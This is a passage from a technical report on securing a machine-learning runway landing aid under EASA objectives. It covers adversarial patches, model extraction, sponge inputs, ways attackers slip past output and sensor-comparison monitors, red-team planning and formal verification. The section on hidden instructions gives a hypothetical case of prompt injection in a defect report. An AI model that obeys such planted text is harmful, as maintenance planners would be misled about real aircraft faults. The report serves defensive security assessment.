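| Runway detection (Li and colleagues) | Altered pixels; the network had trained against the same algorithms | Error rose from 19.5% to 21.4% on synthetic images and from 26.3% to 29.0% on real ones | Digital |
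| Taxiing (*SAVER*) | Random pixel noise, no attacker | Less than 90% likelihood of being within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres | Simulated |
| Aircraft detection (Ghazanfari and colleagues) | Printable patches scaled to the aircraft's size in the image | Average precision fell by up to 48% | Image data sets |
| Drone following a person (Xie and colleagues) | Umbrella, with full knowledge of the tracking network | 100% success in pulling the drone dangerously close | Physical |
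| Drone camera mount (*Banshee*) | Injected sound, with no knowledge of the drone's built-in tracking software | Target switched in 60% of attempts | Physical, in flight |
| Collision avoidance (Ghazanfari and colleagues) | False aircraft signals | Unnecessary advice in about 44% of encounters, and nearly 79% between 2,350 and 13,300 feet above ground | Simulated |

The drone results are the most convincing because the attacks worked on drones in flight. The umbrella also led to the capture or crash of three commercial drones whose software the researchers could not inspect. But a drone that follows a person stays within about 20 metres of the attacker and continuously corrects its course, whereas an aeroplane on approach passes a board beside the runway in seconds, and a pilot, not the landing aid, flies it. None of these experiments flew a landing aid towards a printed pattern near a runway,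 so the developer would have to run that test.

In the taxiing simulation, noise that was not aimed at anything kept the aircraft from settling reliably near the centreline. An attacker who chose the changes could probably cause the same failure with smaller ones.

A false signal can do harm even when a collision avoidance system uses no neural network. ACAS X follows decision tables, and the spoofed aircraft still caused altitude deviations of about 590 feet on average. Replacing the tables with a network would not fix this weakness and might add the errors that *DeepSafe* found.

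### Learning about a model from its outputs

Suppose someone mounts an oracle attack on the four-pixel classifier and can read its score. A black image gives −0.3, which is the constant in the formula. An image with only the first pixel white gives 0.7, so the first weight is 0.7 − (−0.3) = 1. Three more queries give the other weights, so the attacker can copy the classifier exactly after five queries, which is called model extraction.

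Copying a linear model with as many inputs as one of the landing aid's images would take 786,433 queries. Someone with a second-hand unit could finish in about 22 hours by feeding it ten images a second. A deep network is harder to copy exactly, so the attacker usually collects a large set of its inputs and outputs and trains a substitute network to imitate them. This is more difficult with the landing aid because conventional software filters the network's results over time before the display shows them. But if the unit stores its weights unencrypted, the attacker may be able to read them from memory without making any queries.

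EASA warns that oracle attacks lead to worse ones. This makes sense because gradient-based attacks need a network's weights, and an attacker can use the weights of a good substitute instead of the real ones. In the risk assessment, the developer should therefore score extraction and evasion together as one attack path instead of rating extraction only as commercial theft.

How much a copy of the model helps an attacker depends on whether an attack designed for one network also works on another. Quaranta (2025) tested published patches meant to hide drones from detectors. They had limited effect on new models, so he designed patches for specific networks. The umbrella patterns, however, affected commercial drones whose models the researchers had not copied. Keeping the weights secret should make evasion less reliable, but developers can't count on it to prevent evasion.

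Other oracle attacks target the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular example was in the training set. This often works because the model is more confident about examples it was trained on. In model inversion, as the researchers use the term, the attacker reconstructs training data from the model's outputs.

Membership inference could show an attacker which airports were missing from the landing aid's training set, where the network may be weakest. Inversion is a greater concern for other applications on EASA's list, such as a tool that assesses trainees' performance, because reconstructed data might expose an individual's record.

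### Inputs that slow the system down

A sponge example is an input designed to make a model use as much time or energy as possible, even if the model still answers correctly. EASA does not include it among the three kinds of attack it suggests considering under IS-01, so an applicant should add it to the threat scenarios for any system that must respond within a set time.

Many networks perform the same calculations for every image, so their running time hardly varies. The risk of overload is usually in the steps around them. Suppose a detector proposes possible runways and the software then compares every pair to remove duplicates, making *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* proposals. An ordinary scene with 20 proposals needs 190 comparisons, but a pattern that produces 2,000 proposals needs 1,999,000. If each comparison takes 10 nanoseconds, the total time rises from about 2 microseconds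 to 20 milliseconds, which is 40% of the 50 milliseconds available for each frame at 20 frames a second.

Running time can also vary in networks that stop early on easy images, on chips that save work by skipping zeros, and in language models, which take longer to write longer answers.

A late answer can be as harmful as a wrong one. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second with its heading 10 degrees off drifts sideways by about 0.87 metres each second. If it starts on the centreline, it passes Boeing's 1.5-metre limit after about 1.7 seconds. A correct steering command that arrives after that is too late to keep it within the limit. On approach at 65 knots, guidance that is two seconds old is based on a position about 67 metres behind the aircraft.

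The developer can limit the work done on each frame by capping the number of proposals. With a cap of 100, the software never makes more than 4,950 comparisons. But if the attacker's pattern produces 100 false proposals with higher confidence than the real runway, the cap causes the software to discard the runway. The developer should therefore include crowded scenes designed to reach the cap in timing tests, and check that the output is correct as well as on time.

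### Instructions hidden in text

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in text that the model will process. Suppose an airline uses a language model to summarise defect reports for its maintenance planners, and a contractor adds a line to one report that instructs the model to describe a recurring fault as resolved. The model receives the airline's instructions and the report as one stream of text, and it has no dependable way to separate commands from data. The planners may then read a summary that describes the fault as resolved.

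This example is hypothetical. The risk depends on what the tool can do. A tool that only drafts summaries causes harm if a person relies on the draft without opening the report. A tool that can close work orders or send messages to air traffic staff could act on the hidden instruction directly. In either case, the attacker only needs to be able to write something that the tool will process.

The second issue of EASA's concept paper does not yet cover language models. Its technical scope is limited to the kinds of machine learning and deep learning described earlier, but EASA includes language models in its wider plans for AI and intends to extend the paper's scope in later issues. An organisation that adopts a language-model tool now can still apply the reasoning behind IS-01 and list every source of text as an entry point. Filters for suspicious phrases catch only wording that someone anticipated,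 so it is safer to give the tool read-only access and have a qualified person check the original documents before any decision that affects airworthiness.

### Defences within the model

Adversarial training is the most direct defence against evasion. At each step the developer searches for the worst small change to a training image, then adjusts the weights *w* to reduce the error on the changed image:

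minimise over *w* the average of [the maximum of *L*(*f̂*(*x* + *r*), *f*(*x*)) over all ‖*r*‖∞ ≤ *ε*]

This makes training slower. If the search takes ten steps, each adjustment of the weights requires about ten extra passes through the network.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a network can recognise a runway from either of two cues. Large painted markings have a value of +1 or −1 and are right 95% of the time. Fine surface texture has a value of +0.05 or −0.05 and is right 99% of the time. Ordinary training teaches the network to rely on the texture, which gives 99% accuracy. But an attacker who can change each value by 0.06 can make the texture cue wrong every time, reducing accuracy to zero. Adversarial training teaches the network to rely on the markings, which such a small change cannot reverse. Accuracy is then 95% with or without an attack,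 four percentage points lower than ordinary training achieves without one.

The effect of adversarial training on accuracy with unaltered images varies. Li and colleagues found no obvious loss of accuracy, since their adversarially trained network had a lower error on these images than the eight other methods they compared it with. However, those methods also differed in design and size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. Under attack, the network's error rose by 1.9 points on synthetic images and 2.7 on real ones, while the other methods got significantly worse.

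The main weakness of this result is that Li and colleagues used the same attack algorithms in training and testing. A network may resist the attacks it was trained on and still fail against others. The landing aid's developer should reserve at least one kind of attack for the final test. The attacks should include large visible patches as well as faint changes to every pixel.

*Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025) reports more demanding tests of Ad_YOLO+, a detector trained on images with patches. Researchers tested it in simulated flights against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and the attacks succeeded less often. Accuracy on clean images also improved. This is better evidence than a test with fixed attacks, but it still comes from a simulator.

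A developer can also filter the input before it reaches the network. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a taxiing network that received images of 8 by 16 pixels, after software had cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose and set the average brightness to a fixed value. An attacker can then alter 128 input values instead of hundreds of thousands, and shrinking the image averages out many small changes.

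Shrinking an image removes detail that a landing aid needs to place a distant runway accurately. It also gives little protection against a large board, which remains visible after the averaging. Noise can still disrupt a network that uses reduced images, as it did with a taxiing network in the *SAVER* test. However, the test added the noise after the reduction, so it does not measure how much the averaging would have helped.

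Other filters look for inconsistency, such as an object whose size changes in a way its movement can't explain. Xie and colleagues designed the umbrella pattern to pass such checks by staying consistent from frame to frame. For ADS-B, a learned detector can look for abnormal traffic. *VizADS-B* (2019) turns the reports from all aircraft in an area into a series of images. It detected most of the five kinds of attack that its developers injected. A patient attacker might still make a ghost aircraft fly realistically enough to pass. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* proposes examining the radio signal itself, because a forger must then imitate the transmitter as well as the message. Because these detectors are also models, the developer has to test them against evasion.

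Limits on queries and outputs slow oracle attacks. They work best for a tool on a central server, where the operator can identify each user, restrict the number of queries and investigate unusual ones. Someone who owns a landing aid can ignore such rules. Even if the unit accepted only one image a second, the 786,433 queries in the earlier example would take only about nine days.

Making outputs less precise often helps less than it seems to. If the four-pixel classifier rounded its scores to the nearest 0.5, the same five queries would still show which weights are positive and which are negative, which is all the attacker needs to choose the direction of each change. Reporting only "runway" or "no runway", without a score, forces the attacker to use many more queries to find where the answer changes.

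For the landing aid, this kind of secrecy conflicts with safety. An attacker can use the uncertainty estimate and the marked picture of the runway to judge how close an altered image has come to causing an error, but the pilot also uses them to judge when not to trust the guidance. The developer should keep both on the display and remove only what the pilot doesn't need, such as raw network outputs on the maintenance port.

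## What design limits the harm when an attack gets through?

Because no known protection works in all cases, EASA wants machine-learning systems to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks. The landing aid's developer therefore has to assume that an attacker will one day make the network misplace the runway, and design the rest of the system to limit the harm. Monitors, other sensors, backups, isolation and the pilot can help, but an attacker who knows how these safeguards work can look for errors they will miss.

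### Checking the input

Under objective EXP-05, the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. A range check only compares values such as altitude with fixed limits. Distribution is harder to check because two conditions, such as a low sun and a wet runway, can each be normal while their combination never occurred in the training data.

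Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe a check that the developer can build from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition has an affinity *α*ᵢ(*x*), which is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 as a new condition *x* moves away from it. The affinities combine as follows:

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*))

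If *x* has an affinity of 0.6 with one recorded condition, 0.5 with another and almost none with the rest, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The monitor accepts *x* if the total reaches a threshold. The developer decides what share of valid conditions the monitor may wrongly reject, then calibrates the threshold to that share on data held back for this purpose. Christensen and colleagues avoid neural networks for this task because a learned detector would need its own training and assurance, and even its own ODD.

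An attacker can still corrupt the records. Because the affinity at a recorded condition is 1, a single false record of a night landing could make the monitor accept similar night landings.

It is easier for an attacker to leave the monitored values nearly unchanged. An 18-by-18-pixel board covers 324 of the image's 262,144 pixels. Even if it turned all of them from black to white, the image's average brightness would rise by only 0.12% of the full scale, far too little for a brightness monitor to detect.

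### Checking the output

Under three more objectives, the system should be able to indicate its confidence in the constituent's output (EXP-04) and monitor whether outputs stay within the expected performance limits (EXP-06) and the required level of confidence (EXP-07). These checks work well when the network is uncertain about an unusual scene, but an attacker with a copy of the model can search for a pattern that causes a large error with high confidence.

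A stronger check uses the runway's geometry. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. The network predicts where known points on the runway appear in the image and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Software then finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit these points, calculates where the points should appear from there, and compares the two sets of points. If the network has misplaced one point, no aircraft position and attitude will fit them all, and the mismatch reveals the error.

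The attacker can avoid a mismatch by moving all four corners to where they would appear from a false position. The four corners have eight coordinates, and the software solves for six unknowns (three for position and three for attitude), so only two independent kinds of error can show up as a mismatch. If inertial sensors supply the attitude, only three unknowns remain and five kinds of error can show up, but a set of corners that matches a possible position still passes.

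The method also depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. A five-pixel mismatch is a concern if the network's estimated uncertainty is one pixel, but unremarkable if it is three. The developer should therefore reject outputs with high uncertainty as well as those with a large mismatch.

### Comparing the camera with other sensors

Suppose the aircraft also has an instrument landing system (ILS) receiver and inertial sensors. In the earlier example, a five-pixel error at 1,000 metres from the threshold made the runway seem 885 metres away. On a 3-degree path, the correct height at 885 metres is 885 × tan 3° ≈ 46.4 metres, so an aircraft at its correct height of 52.4 metres appears 6 metres too high. A pilot who corrects for this will fly 6 metres below the proper path.

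Let *c* be the height above or below the path according to the camera, and *i* the same quantity according to the ILS. The landing aid withdraws its guidance if |*c* − *i*| exceeds a threshold. For illustration, the camera's error at this distance has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the ILS error 1.5 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of:

√(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 metres

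The developer sets the threshold at three times this value, or 7.5 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution and stay nearly constant during an approach, the aid will withdraw correct guidance on about one approach in 370. The table shows how often the comparison detects an attack that shifts the camera's estimate.

| False offset | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 3 metres | 4% |
| 6 metres | 27% |
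| 10 metres | 84% |
| 15 metres | 99.9% |

The five-pixel attack would usually go undetected. A 5-metre threshold would catch it 66% of the time, but the aid would then withdraw correct guidance on about one approach in 22, and pilots might stop using it.

Inertial sensors drift too much to give a position on their own for long, but they measure movement accurately over a few seconds. Suppose the aid also rejects any five-second period in which the camera and inertial measurements of the aircraft's movement relative to the path differ by more than 2 metres. This check detects a pattern that suddenly shifts the estimate by 6 metres, but not an offset that grows by 0.3 metres each second, which adds only 1.5 metres in five seconds but reaches 6 metres after 20.

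An attacker who also forges the ILS signal can shift *c* and *i* by the same amount, so there is no difference to detect. This is harder because the two attacks must match throughout the approach. But forging the ILS signal alone is enough to make the aid withdraw correct guidance, since comparing two sources does not reveal which one is wrong.

The comparison is also unavailable at runways without an ILS, where pilots may need the landing aid most. There the aid would have to use GPS and terrain data, and an attacker can spoof GPS from outside the airfield.

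The developer can make the remaining errors less dangerous by limiting where the aid gives guidance. The specimen answer to G2.d removed guidance below 300 feet (91 metres), about 1,745 metres from the runway threshold on this path. If the sensor errors grow in proportion to distance, the comparison threshold at that point would be about 13 metres. An undetected offset of that size would leave the aircraft at a height of 78 metres, with time for the pilot to correct the path by eye.

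### Why a second network may fail too

The developer might instead add a second network and withdraw the guidance when the two disagree. The chance that an attack fools both is:

*P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B, given that it fooled A)

If an attack fools network A 80% of the time, and 75% of those successes (the transfer rate) also fool network B, it fools both 60% of the time.

A second copy of a model may be vulnerable to the same attack even if it is trained on different images. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), researchers altered images to fool one object detector, then showed them to another with the same architecture but different training data. The second detector's mean average precision, a common measure of accuracy, fell from 58.70% to 13.14%.

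Networks with different designs can share weaknesses too. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) reports that 75.5% of the unusual object positions that fooled an image classifier also fooled a detector trained on another data set. These attacks used familiar objects at strange angles, with no special pattern added. One likely cause is that photo collections contain few such angles. Two landing networks could share a gap in the same way if both were trained on photos of runways taken in the same conditions.

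Other experiments found less transfer. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) reports that images designed to fool Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, had very little effect on another detector, SSD. Transfer was not always high even between detectors that shared a feature extractor. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020), attacks transferred well between two versions of Faster R-CNN but less well to SSD. Choosing a different design can therefore help, but a developer cannot predict how much from the architecture alone.

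Patches designed for aerial images have transferred well to models the attacker did not know. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports that average precision fell by up to 87.86% when the attacker knew the model and up to 85.48% when the attacker did not. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) reports attacks on three detectors that combine visible and infrared images. The table shows how often each patch succeeded.

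| Detector attacked | Patch designed for YOLOv8 | Patch designed for C2Former | Patch designed for COMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 88.86% | 82.78% | 78.44% |
| C2Former | 90.61% | 91.26% | 86.96% |
| COMO | 59.26% | 63.95% | 64.23% |

COMO resisted best, but a patch designed for C2Former fooled it almost as often as one designed for COMO itself. COMO's advantage came from being harder to fool in general, and an attacker gained little by designing a patch specifically for it.

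These detectors already use two sensors, but the attack succeeds by exploiting how they match the visible and infrared images. Adding an infrared camera to the landing aid's network would therefore not provide an independent check. The developer would do better to calculate a position from each camera separately and compare the results in conventional software.

An attacker can also search from the start for a pattern that increases the errors of two networks. According to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), designing an attack against several models makes it more effective against a model the attacker has not seen.

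The published rates may overstate the danger to the landing aid. Most measure how often a detector misses or misidentifies an object, but an attack on the landing aid would pass a comparison only if both networks reported nearly the same false position. If the pattern shifts one estimate by 10 metres and the other by 1 metre, the disagreement reveals the attack. The developer needs to measure how often attacks pass the comparison on its own networks, including attacks with patterns designed to move both estimates to the same false position.

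### Safety nets and backups

If a system has few enough possible inputs, the developer can check them all in advance. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for HCAS and VCAS, simplified collision avoidance systems that advise on turns and on climbs or descents. The advice is stored in a lookup table that needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight management computer may have only 512 MB. Neural networks can store the table in far less space, but they get some entries wrong.

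The researchers trained networks on the whole table, ran them on every entry and saved the entries they got wrong, with the correct answers, in a much smaller table. In flight, the software rounds the situation to the nearest entry and looks for it in the smaller table. If the entry is there, the software uses the saved answer; otherwise it uses the network's. This combination of a network and a table of corrections is called a safety net.

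| System | Networks | Correct without help | Corrections needed (calculated) | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 99.65% | About 7,500 | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 97.77% | About 814,000 | 222.83 MiB |

Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes gave the best balance between accuracy and size. A less accurate network needs a larger table of corrections, but the network and table together still give the right answer at every entry. Christensen and colleagues argue that this design satisfies several of EASA's learning assurance objectives by construction, because the error on new inputs is zero across the whole grid.

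The safety net was designed to catch a network's own mistakes, but it also blocks one kind of attack. The software rounds every input before the network receives it, so an attacker can't exploit an unchecked input that lies between two entries. The small input changes that *DeepSafe* found therefore wouldn't work.

False sensor readings remain a threat. HCAS stores bearings 9 degrees apart, so a reading of 4.4 degrees rounds to 0 and one of 4.6 degrees rounds to 9. Near a boundary, a slight change in the reading can select the advice stored for the neighbouring bearing. If an attacker fakes an aircraft, the system will give the correct advice for an encounter that isn't happening. The corrections also need the same signature protection as the weights, because someone who can edit them can choose the advice directly.

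Size is the other limit. HCAS and VCAS cover only part of what the real systems do, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of situations would need up to about 10,000 times as many table entries. No table gives the right answer for every image the landing aid could receive, because with 256 brightness levels for each of 786,432 pixel values, the number of possible images has almost 1.9 million digits.

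The landing aid needs a conventional backup instead. Under SRM-02, EASA suggests monitoring the constituent's output, taking the system out of use when necessary, and recovering through a traditional backup. An attacker may want to trigger this switch. A crude board beside the runway could make the corners inconsistent and so switch the aid to GPS guidance that the attacker has already spoofed. The developer should therefore score attacks on the backup as though the network had already failed. If the backup is too easy to attack, showing no guidance may be safer, provided the aircraft is high enough.

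### Isolation and the pilot

Isolation limits what else an intruder can reach after taking control of the landing aid's processing unit. The unit could send data to the display over a one-way link and have no connection to the flight controls. The monitor should run on separate hardware, since an intruder who controls the network's computer could otherwise also switch off the monitor.

These barriers do not stop a false position that reaches the display through the permitted link. They also weaken when the system gains new functions. If the developer later connects the aid to an autopilot, the autopilot will steer the aircraft using the same false position, without the pilot's involvement.

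The pilot can override the guidance, and EASA's suggestions for SRM-02 include the ability to switch off a machine-learning function. But EASA cautions in its 2026 conference paper that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person also needs a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and means of recovery.

Time is often the main difficulty. At 65 knots on a 3-degree path, an aircraft descends about 1.75 metres each second. If the pilot takes eight seconds to notice that the guidance has gone, look up and start to climb, the aircraft loses 14 metres. That loss is acceptable if the guidance disappears at a height of 52 metres, but at 15 metres it leaves only 1 metre above the ground.

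An attacker can exploit a pilot who trusts the system too much or too little. A pilot who relies on the display may follow a small false offset, and one who has seen several false alarms may ignore a real warning. A message such as "camera and ILS disagree" is more useful than a general failure light because the pilot then knows that neither source is safe to trust.

### Can these safeguards make up for a security gap?

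Under SRM-01, the applicant decides whether gaps in learning assurance or explainability leave a risk that needs an additional layer of protection, called safety risk mitigation. This layer is more likely to be needed at higher AI levels and in more critical functions. If it is needed, SRM-02 calls for the applicant to provide it. The safety assessment has to cover the layer, which may need to be independent of the AI/ML constituent.

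EASA does not let this layer compensate for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or the ethics assessment. The ILS comparison shows why this makes sense for security. If the network's ordinary dangerous errors are all 15 metres or more, the comparison cuts the number that go undetected by a factor of at least 740. But an attacker who chooses a 6-metre offset gets past it 73% of the time. Evidence that a monitor catches ordinary errors therefore cannot replace evidence that it stops an attack.

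The rule still lets the developer use a monitor or backup as a security measure. EASA wants systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks, which practically requires one. The developer can count its effect in the security risk assessment, but still has to identify the threats under IS-01 and show under IS-03 that the measure works against them. For example, a developer who never considered poisoned labels has no basis for claiming that the comparison would catch their effects.

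The separation is harder to maintain for robustness. Suppose the developer tests the network against altered pixels but not against printed boards. Safety risk mitigation may cover this missing test if it is classed as a gap in LM-13, the learning assurance objective on robustness, but not if it is classed as missing verification under IS-03. EASA refers to the LM-13 guidance as an example of how to verify protection against evasion. An applicant could therefore describe a security gap as a learning assurance gap and apply the more lenient rule.

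This overlap could continue in future rules, since Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article, lists safety risk mitigation among the key elements of EASA's proposed framework. It is safer to apply the stricter rule whenever an attacker could exploit the gap. The landing aid's developer could still use the ILS comparison to support its case under LM-13, but the untested boards would remain an open item in the security risk assessment until they were tested against the complete system.

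## How can a developer show that the protections work?

A developer needs several kinds of evidence to show that a security measure works. EASA names analysis, security-oriented robustness testing and reviews in its concept paper, and AMC 20-42 adds refutation testing where necessary. Each can find faults that the others miss. Take the comparison with the instrument landing system (ILS), which withdraws the landing aid's guidance when the two height readings differ by more than 7.5 metres:

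- Analysis predicts how the comparison should behave, for example that it will catch a 6-metre offset 27% of the time.
- In a review, an engineer who did not write the software reads the code, and might discover that it skips the comparison when the ILS signal is weak.
- In robustness testing, engineers feed the unit false offsets, missing signals and malformed data, and count how often it responds correctly.
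- In refutation testing, people try to bring the aircraft below the path unnoticed by any route they can find. They might jam the ILS so that the comparison never runs.

Refutation testing does not produce a failure rate. If the landing aid completes 300 randomly chosen approaches without a dangerous error, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate on such approaches is below about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The developer cannot calculate a similar limit from 300 failed attacks, because a later attacker may try a better method.

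### A red-team exercise on the landing aid

In a red-team exercise, testers pursue an attacker's goal instead of working through a list of checks. The developer and the testers should agree on five things before they start. The figures in this example are invented.

To succeed, the testers must make the unit display guidance that is wrong by at least 6 metres but still marked valid, at a height above 300 feet. They may attack the camera's view, the radio signals and the maintenance port. They test the complete unit because a pattern that fools the network may have no effect after the filter smooths the network's results over time. Another team tests the developer's signing server.

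A developer can test the protections with attack teams that have different levels of knowledge. One team receives the weights, the monitoring software and its thresholds. Another has only a second-hand unit and public documents. If the informed team fails, that is strong evidence that the protections work, because few real attackers will know more. The uninformed team's effort helps the developer set the protection score, which measures how difficult an attack is.

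Both teams begin at a workbench, where the camera faces a screen and they can try thousands of images a day. They then print their best patterns on boards, take them to a closed airfield and fly approaches with a safety pilot who ignores the display.

**Stopping rule.** Each team has 40 working days. When an attack succeeds, the team stops work on that attack path and continues with the others. If the developer repairs a weakness, the testers receive the new version and ten more days to attack it. Without this step, the repair would be tested only against the attack it was designed to stop.

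**Record of findings.** The testers log every attempt, including failures, with the software version, the input, the time spent and the result. For example, the risk assessment might give the printed-board attack 8 points for preparation, 6 for the window of opportunity and 8 for execution, a protection score of 22. If the uninformed team then succeeds in nine days with free software and a hired printer, the developer lowers the scores to 4, 5 and 3, a total of 12. The threat level rises from low to high, so the risk is no longer acceptable for a Hazardous condition.

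### What the stability and robustness objectives require

Five of EASA's objectives deal with how a model responds to disturbances. EASA uses "stability" for small disturbances that occur in normal operation, such as camera noise, and "robustness" for adverse conditions. ISO and IEC standards tend to use "robustness" for both, according to the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project for EASA. An applicant who receives a supplier's "robustness report" should therefore check whether it covers more than noise tests.

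| Objective | What the applicant examines | Example for the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Whether training gives similar models when the data or settings vary | Train ten networks with different random starting weights and a few wrong labels, then compare the corners they predict |
| LM-12 | Whether the trained model stays stable throughout the ODD | Add camera noise to images from every part of the ODD, including its edges |
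| LM-13 | Whether the trained model is robust in adverse conditions | Test images with fog or snow, images from a different distribution than the training data (out-of-distribution images), and images that attack software has altered |
| IMP-09 | Whether the converted model stays stable throughout the ODD | Repeat the noise tests on the aircraft's computer |
| IMP-10 | Whether the converted model is robust in adverse conditions | Repeat the fog, snow and out-of-distribution tests on the aircraft's computer |

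EASA's guidance on attacks is under the heading "MOC LM-13", though EASA refers to it as "MOC LM-13-1" under IS-03. It recommends adversarial test cases, which EASA describes as cases that do not come from the requirements but may affect the constituent's expected behaviour. EASA suggests using optimisation software to search for harmful inputs as an adversary would. The developer can add the inputs it finds to the data set and retrain the network. Those inputs are then no longer a fair test, because the network has trained on them, so the developer has to search again on the retrained network.

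EASA's suggestions for IMP-10 include edge cases and out-of-distribution cases but not adversarial ones. An applicant could follow them and still attack only the trained model, not the converted model that runs on the aircraft. Conversion might move the predicted corners by no more than 0.3 pixels on ordinary images but by much more on an image designed to exploit rounding. The developer should therefore repeat the attacks on the converted model.

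Covering the ODD does not fill this gap. EASA wants the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. The landing aid's ODD has eight parameters, such as altitude and contrast. If the developer divides each into five ranges, there are 28 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 700 cases. Testing every combination of all eight would take 390,625 cases. Neither set of tests would cover a printed board beside the runway, because the board is not one of the eight parameters.

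### Why a low average error proves little

An ordinary test measures the network's average error over the test set, but an attacker looks for the input that causes the largest error. The average can hide serious errors even among the test images. If the network is off by 1 pixel on 9,990 images and by 20 pixels on the other ten, the average error is (9,990 × 1 + 10 × 20) / 10,000 ≈ 1.02 pixels, well within a limit of 2. But an attacker who can recreate one of those ten scenes can cause a 20-pixel error every time. At 1,000 metres from the threshold, an error of that size in the wrong direction makes the runway appear about 340 metres too near.

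A test set may also contain no bad images at all. The classifier in the earlier comparison between noise and attack adds up 786,432 pixel values with weights of equal size. Random noise typically moves its score by *S*, and an attacker who changes each value by as much as the noise does can move it by 887*S*. If every test image has a score 10*S* away from the point where the answer changes, noise will practically never change an answer, so the measured error is 0%. But the attacker needs only 10/887 of the noise level, or slightly more than 1%, to change the answer on every image.

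Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows why more noise tests cannot replace a search for the worst case. The developer should report both the average error and the largest error found at each size of change and in each part of the ODD. The largest error found is only a lower limit on the true worst case, because a better search might find a larger one. The developer needs a proof to get an upper limit.

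### Formal verification

Formal verification treats a network as a mathematical formula and proves a statement about every input within a stated range. A tiny network shows how. It has one input *x* between 0 and 1, two internal nodes and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 0.5)

*h*₂ = max(0, 0.5 − *x*)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The claim is that *y* never exceeds 0.6. Abstract interpretation, a quick method, calculates a range for each node. Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 0.5, so *y* is at most 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method does not account for the fact that *h*₁ and *h*₂ cannot both be 0.5 at the same time.

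The proof splits the inputs into two cases. If *x* is at least 0.5, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = *x* − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. If *x* is less than 0.5, then *h*₁ = 0 and *y* = 0.5 − *x*, which is also at most 0.5. These cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 0.5.

Each node that can be either zero or positive may double the number of cases. A network with 300 such nodes could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Practical tools therefore first calculate the range of values each node can take, then split a node into separate cases only where necessary.

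The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined an experimental version with 45 networks. Each network takes five inputs (the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft), has six hidden layers of 50 nodes, and outputs a score for each of five possible pieces of advice.

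The researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should have and used a solver to search for counterexamples. The solver proved that all 42 networks they checked for one property never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is close ahead and flying towards the drone. These proofs took 28,156 seconds in total, or about 11 minutes per network. Proving another property for a single network took about 50 hours, and some searches ran out of time. The solver also found counterexamples to some properties, which ordinary testing could have missed.

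Tools have improved considerably since then. In an annual competition for neural network verification, the leading tools can answer nearly all of the 186 standard questions about these networks within about two minutes each. They can also check much larger image networks, but usually only for small changes to one image at a time. EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but notes that they appear limited to such local evaluations. The MLEAP Consortium reached the same conclusion, except for some networks with few inputs.

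The landing aid's developer could try to prove that no corner moves by more than 1 pixel when each value in a particular image changes by at most one brightness level out of 256. That proof would cover 3⁷⁸⁶⁴³² possible images, a number with about 375,000 digits. Yet it would probably not cover the next camera frame, because the aircraft's movement would change many values by more than one level. Nobody can write a formula for "every image of a runway", so the developer cannot extend the proof to the whole ODD the way the ACAS Xu researchers could with distances and speeds.

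Even a proof for all inputs does not protect ACAS Xu from forged sensor readings. The proof may also assume exact arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds its results. A proof about one piece of advice does not show that a whole encounter ends safely. To check the whole encounter, engineers can use reachability analysis, which calculates every position the aircraft could reach as the network gives one piece of advice after another.

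### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with networks too large for most formal tools because it needs only their outputs. It suits classifiers, so suppose the landing aid has a separate check that answers "runway" or "no runway". The developer makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation *σ* to each, runs the check on every copy, and takes the majority answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a limit on how much an attacker can change the image before the majority answer might change.

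Let *p* be the probability that the network classifies a noisy copy as "runway". Let ‖*r*‖₂ be the size of the attacker's change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

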